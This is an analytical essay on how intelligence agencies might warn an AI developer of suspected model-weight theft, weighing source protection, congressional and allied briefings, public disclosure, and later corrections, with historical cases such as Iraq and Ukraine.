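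The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agency asks A to do. Under the cost rule described earlier, a short search is justified at a much lower probability of theft than a delayed training run. But A counts only its own losses. If the laboratory could use the stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, the public would bear much of the damage. The agency may therefore have good reason to request a search that A would not pay for itself, and the government could offer to pay for it.

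A's reaction to a warning can expose the source even if the tear line is careful and nobody leaks the warning. If the laboratory's staff discuss the copy at a meeting on Monday and A replaces every password on Thursday, a hacker inside A's network may conclude that someone at the meeting talked. In the Second World War, British forces sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over an Axis convoy before attacking it, so that the enemy would blame the plane and not suspect that Britain was reading its messages. An agency could similarly suggest that A change its passwords when a vendor releases an important patch, as long as the wait is short.

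The risk to the source also grows with the number of readers. Suppose a warning to company A is worth $15 million on average, after A's own costs, and has a 3% chance of exposing the source. Sending it is worthwhile if losing the source would cost the government less than $500 million ($15 million ÷ 0.03). If staff at six companies read the warning and the chance of exposure rises to 17%, but only A benefits, that limit falls to about $90 million. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a foreign government would imprison or kill the source.

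The argument for an early warning is strong when the agency can tell the developer which records to preserve and search without describing the source. It is weaker when the developer could search only if told a detail that is dangerous to share, such as the model's codename. It can fail completely if the agency suspects the employee who would receive the warning and can't find someone else to tell.

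### Legislators and allies

Legislators can ask an agency why it has waited two months to call company A, though they can't search the company's logs. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, but it does not clearly require them to pass on every untested report about a company.

Developers also brief legislators. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings also touched on the White House's distillation memorandum. If both the agency and the developer briefed a committee on a suspected theft, its staff could compare the two accounts, but they would have to ask whether the developer was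 only repeating what the agency had told it.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes that a working group of federal agencies report regularly to Congress on AI risks to national security. A fixed schedule would make it harder for officials to withhold a suspicion until disclosing it suited them. But even a quarterly report could come after A's logs had expired, so it can't replace a direct warning to A.

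Confidential briefings also leak. In early February 2022, General Mark Milley reportedly told members of Congress in a closed briefing that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. The press published the estimate within days, and it proved wrong.

Allies may have evidence of their own, such as a second source at the laboratory or records of its chip purchases. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that a government with intelligence that someone has broken an international rule often keeps quiet to protect its sources. It shares more when an international organisation can receive the intelligence and keep it secret.

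The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combined its own evidence with a government's intelligence in a dispute with North Korea. In 1992 its inspectors found that their samples did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites, and the IAEA showed them to its board in February 1993. The IAEA could then use both kinds of evidence to press for an inspection. The better evidence did not end the dispute, because North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

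Nobody has set up such an organisation for stolen weights. If one existed, it could in principle compare A's logs with reports from several intelligence services and tell each contributor only the result. But it would have no right to inspect a foreign laboratory, whereas the IAEA could at least demand access.

### The case for telling the public

Whether a rival has a powerful model affects decisions such as how quickly hospitals patch their software, how investors price A's shares, and which chips allies sell abroad. If the government stays silent, others still make these decisions, but without its evidence.

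They may also rely on rumours. In late November 2026, Anthropic shared a finding about encryption with a small group of cryptographers before publishing it. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* reports that rumours spread among cryptocurrency investors for about a week before the finding came out. The published attack was theoretical and did not threaten bitcoin.

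Silence also lets officials choose a convenient moment to speak. In 2016 the Obama administration waited until October to blame Russia publicly for hacking the DNC, partly because officials feared that voters would see the accusation as an attempt to help Hillary Clinton. A deadline would help more than a promise of openness, which still lets officials choose when to disclose. For example, a rule could require an agency to publish a suspicion within six months or explain to an inspector general why it had not.

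The public can also understand statements that express uncertainty. The experiments suggest that readers understand probability words better when a number appears beside them. Officials who fear that a hedged warning will confuse people can therefore add numbers before deciding against publishing it.

### Four objections and the replies to them

Sources are in greater danger when the government tells the public, because the laboratory hears the statement too. Even "we suspect that someone has stolen an American model" could prompt the laboratory to move the files and question its staff. The government can wait until its source is safe or until it can cite other evidence, such as A's logs. If it can do neither, the danger to the source is usually a decisive reason not to tell the public.

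Public suspicion can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. When the chance of theft is 24%, most such suspicions will be false. After the September advisory on distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table" for firms whose distillation amounted to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A wrongly suspected laboratory could lose customers and access to chips long before anyone cleared it. The government can leave out the laboratory's name, but this gives little protection if only two or three foreign laboratories could run the model.

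Carnegie and Carson argue in a 2018 article that publicising violations of a rule can weaken it, because other states learn that cheating is common and become more willing to cheat themselves. Their example is American secrecy about nuclear proliferation. Publicising a suspected weight theft might likewise persuade another government that it needs to steal a model too, or persuade American developers to cut safety testing to stay ahead. But the same news could also make developers spend more on security. Nobody has tested either effect for AI, and a statement about one possible theft is weaker evidence of how common theft is than a confirmed case would be.

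Others may also repeat the suspicion without its caveats, as politicians and editors did with the Iraq estimate. The government can make this harder by saying how likely the theft is in the headline and the first sentence.

A public warning about methods avoids many of these problems. Developers could use the signs of distillation listed in the September advisory without knowing which companies were responsible. The companies' names mattered more for sanctions and diplomacy than for defence.

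Publishing defensive methods can still help the people they target. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also suggested quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. Distillers can read that advice and check whether their answers have become worse. A customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Poorly chosen technical clues can also cause false alarms. In December 2016 the US government published internet addresses that it linked to Russian hackers. A Vermont electricity company found that one of its laptops had contacted a listed address, and *The Washington Post* reported that Russians had hacked into the power grid. The laptop was not connected to the grid, and the newspaper soon reported that an employee had apparently triggered the alert by checking his Yahoo email.

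On balance, the government should usually warn A first and publish the methods later. It should publish the suspicion itself only if that would let people outside A do something useful that they could not do knowing the methods alone.

### Three public warnings on incomplete evidence

In 2020, governments warned that foreign states were trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. On 13 May, the FBI and CISA issued a notice saying they were investigating attempts by hackers linked to China to steal such research. The agencies advised research organisations to patch their systems, require stronger logins and watch for unusual activity, but the notice contained no technical clues for finding these hackers.

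Britain, Canada and the United States issued a more useful joint advisory on 16 July. They blamed the Dukes, the group the FBI had warned the DNC about in 2015, and listed signs of its malware that a laboratory could search for. Britain estimated a more than 95% chance that the group belonged to Russian intelligence and an 80–90% chance that it was after COVID-19 research. Russia denied the charge.

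Later evidence confirmed that states were targeting the research but left the extent of the theft unclear. Five days after the joint advisory, American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese hackers. They accused the two of looking for weaknesses in vaccine developers' networks, but not of obtaining vaccine research. In November Microsoft reported Russian and North Korean attacks on seven companies involved in vaccines and treatments, some of them successful. The July advisory was useful even before anyone could measure the losses, because laboratories could check their own machines.

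The warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had a broader audience. From late 2021, American officials described Russian troop movements and plans in unusual detail. Governments could prepare sanctions and send weapons, and foreigners could leave Ukraine. Ukrainians had fewer good choices. In January 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

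Commercial satellites also photographed the troops, so outsiders could check that part of the intelligence, but they could not check a US claim on 3 February that Russia planned to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack. When reporters asked for evidence, a State Department spokesman offered only the government's own statement. Russia invaded on 24 February, which confirmed the central warning. The video never appeared, either because the disclosure stopped it or because the report was wrong.

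That success can make the practice look safer than it is. In April 2022, NBC News reported that American officials had acknowledged releasing some low-confidence intelligence, including a claim that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. The officials wanted to deter Russia, but audiences who trusted the invasion warning had no way to know that the chemical weapons claim rested on weaker evidence.

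On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies withheld the discoveries and said they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

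Officials did not identify the discovery or the companies that made it. One told reporters that it was different from Anthropic's published work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something." WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that he added that he could not yet give all the details.

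Network operators could act without those details. The NSA told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods and suggested larger versions of established ones as a stopgap, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators were to isolate and monitor equipment they could not fix immediately. The government was already urging them to change their encryption because of quantum computers, so the work would be useful even if the new discovery turned out to be minor.

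The warning gave everyone else less information. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The confusion is weak evidence against hedged warnings in general, because the agencies gave no likelihood or confidence level and used the phrases "significant threat" and "no immediate and widespread threat", which readers could easily take as a contradiction.

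Bitcoin fell to a two-year low the day after the warning, although it had already lost about a quarter of its value in November. With little else to go on, people looked for clues in how officials behaved. In Shukla and Lee's *Crypto's crisis of faith deepens as AI threatens to crack Bitcoin's code*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi reasons that the NSA would have handled the announcement differently if cryptocurrencies were in immediate danger. Press reports relayed in Cornelißen's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) suggest otherwise. They claim that the NSA had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, which neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied.

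In early December, officials had still not published the discovery, so outsiders could not judge whether the warning was proportionate. They would have the same difficulty judging a public statement about stolen weights. Most people could also do less in response, because no upgrade protects them from a copied model the way new encryption protects a network. And there might never be an event, like the invasion of Ukraine, that shows whether the suspicion was right.

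### Who corrects a warning?

If the agency later changes its assessment of the theft, A may not find out. The CIA is the first to know that its source has become more or less credible, but the FBI may be the only agency that knows who received the warning. A may also have passed the warning on to an outside security firm, two directors and a regulator, who may not find out either.

Before the Iraq war, a correction failed to stop the US government from using a discredited source. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi defector had fabricated information. A presidential commission later found that his claims about mobile biological laboratories had nevertheless reappeared in intelligence reports. They also appeared in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA withdrew the reports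 of another defector, code-named Curveball, only in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

The agency that produced the report should be required to announce any important change in its judgement, and whoever delivered the warning should keep a list of recipients and pass the change on to them. A should do the same for everyone it told. ODNI's analytic standards already require analysts to explain changes in their judgements, but they govern intelligence reports and don't guarantee that a company will hear of the change.

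An agency gains credit by quickly reporting that a suspicion has grown stronger, but withdrawing one is embarrassing and may reveal that a source lied. Until the agency withdraws its warning, A might still be paying for a delayed training run. If every warning lapsed after 90 days unless the agency renewed it, A would not have to guess whether silence meant that the agency still believed the report.

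The agency may sometimes have a good reason to delay a public correction. For example, if it discovers that the laboratory planted the story, it may not want the laboratory to know it has been found out. The agency can still tell A in person. It can also change its stated likelihood without giving the reason, as long as A learns which protective steps it can now stop.

If a company assures customers that nobody has copied its weights and later finds an unexplained transfer, it too should correct the assurance promptly. Microsoft failed to do this with its mistaken account of the stolen signing key. Egan and colleagues recommend a formal process for reviewing AI incidents, which could also check whether corrections reached everyone who received the original claim.

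Suppose the CIA finds that its source invented the report about A. The resemblance between the models alone gives a probability of theft of about 14%, and a fruitless search with the success rates used above lowers it to about 8%. The agency could then write:

> On 1 September we judged it unlikely (about 25%) that the laboratory had a copy of your unreleased model's weights. We now judge it very unlikely (about 8%). We have moderate confidence in the new judgement. We have withdrawn the report behind our warning, and your search found no unexplained transfer. We have told everyone who received the warning. You may wish to end any restrictions you imposed only because of the warning.

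A could then restore access for the engineers who had lost it, some of whom may never have known why.
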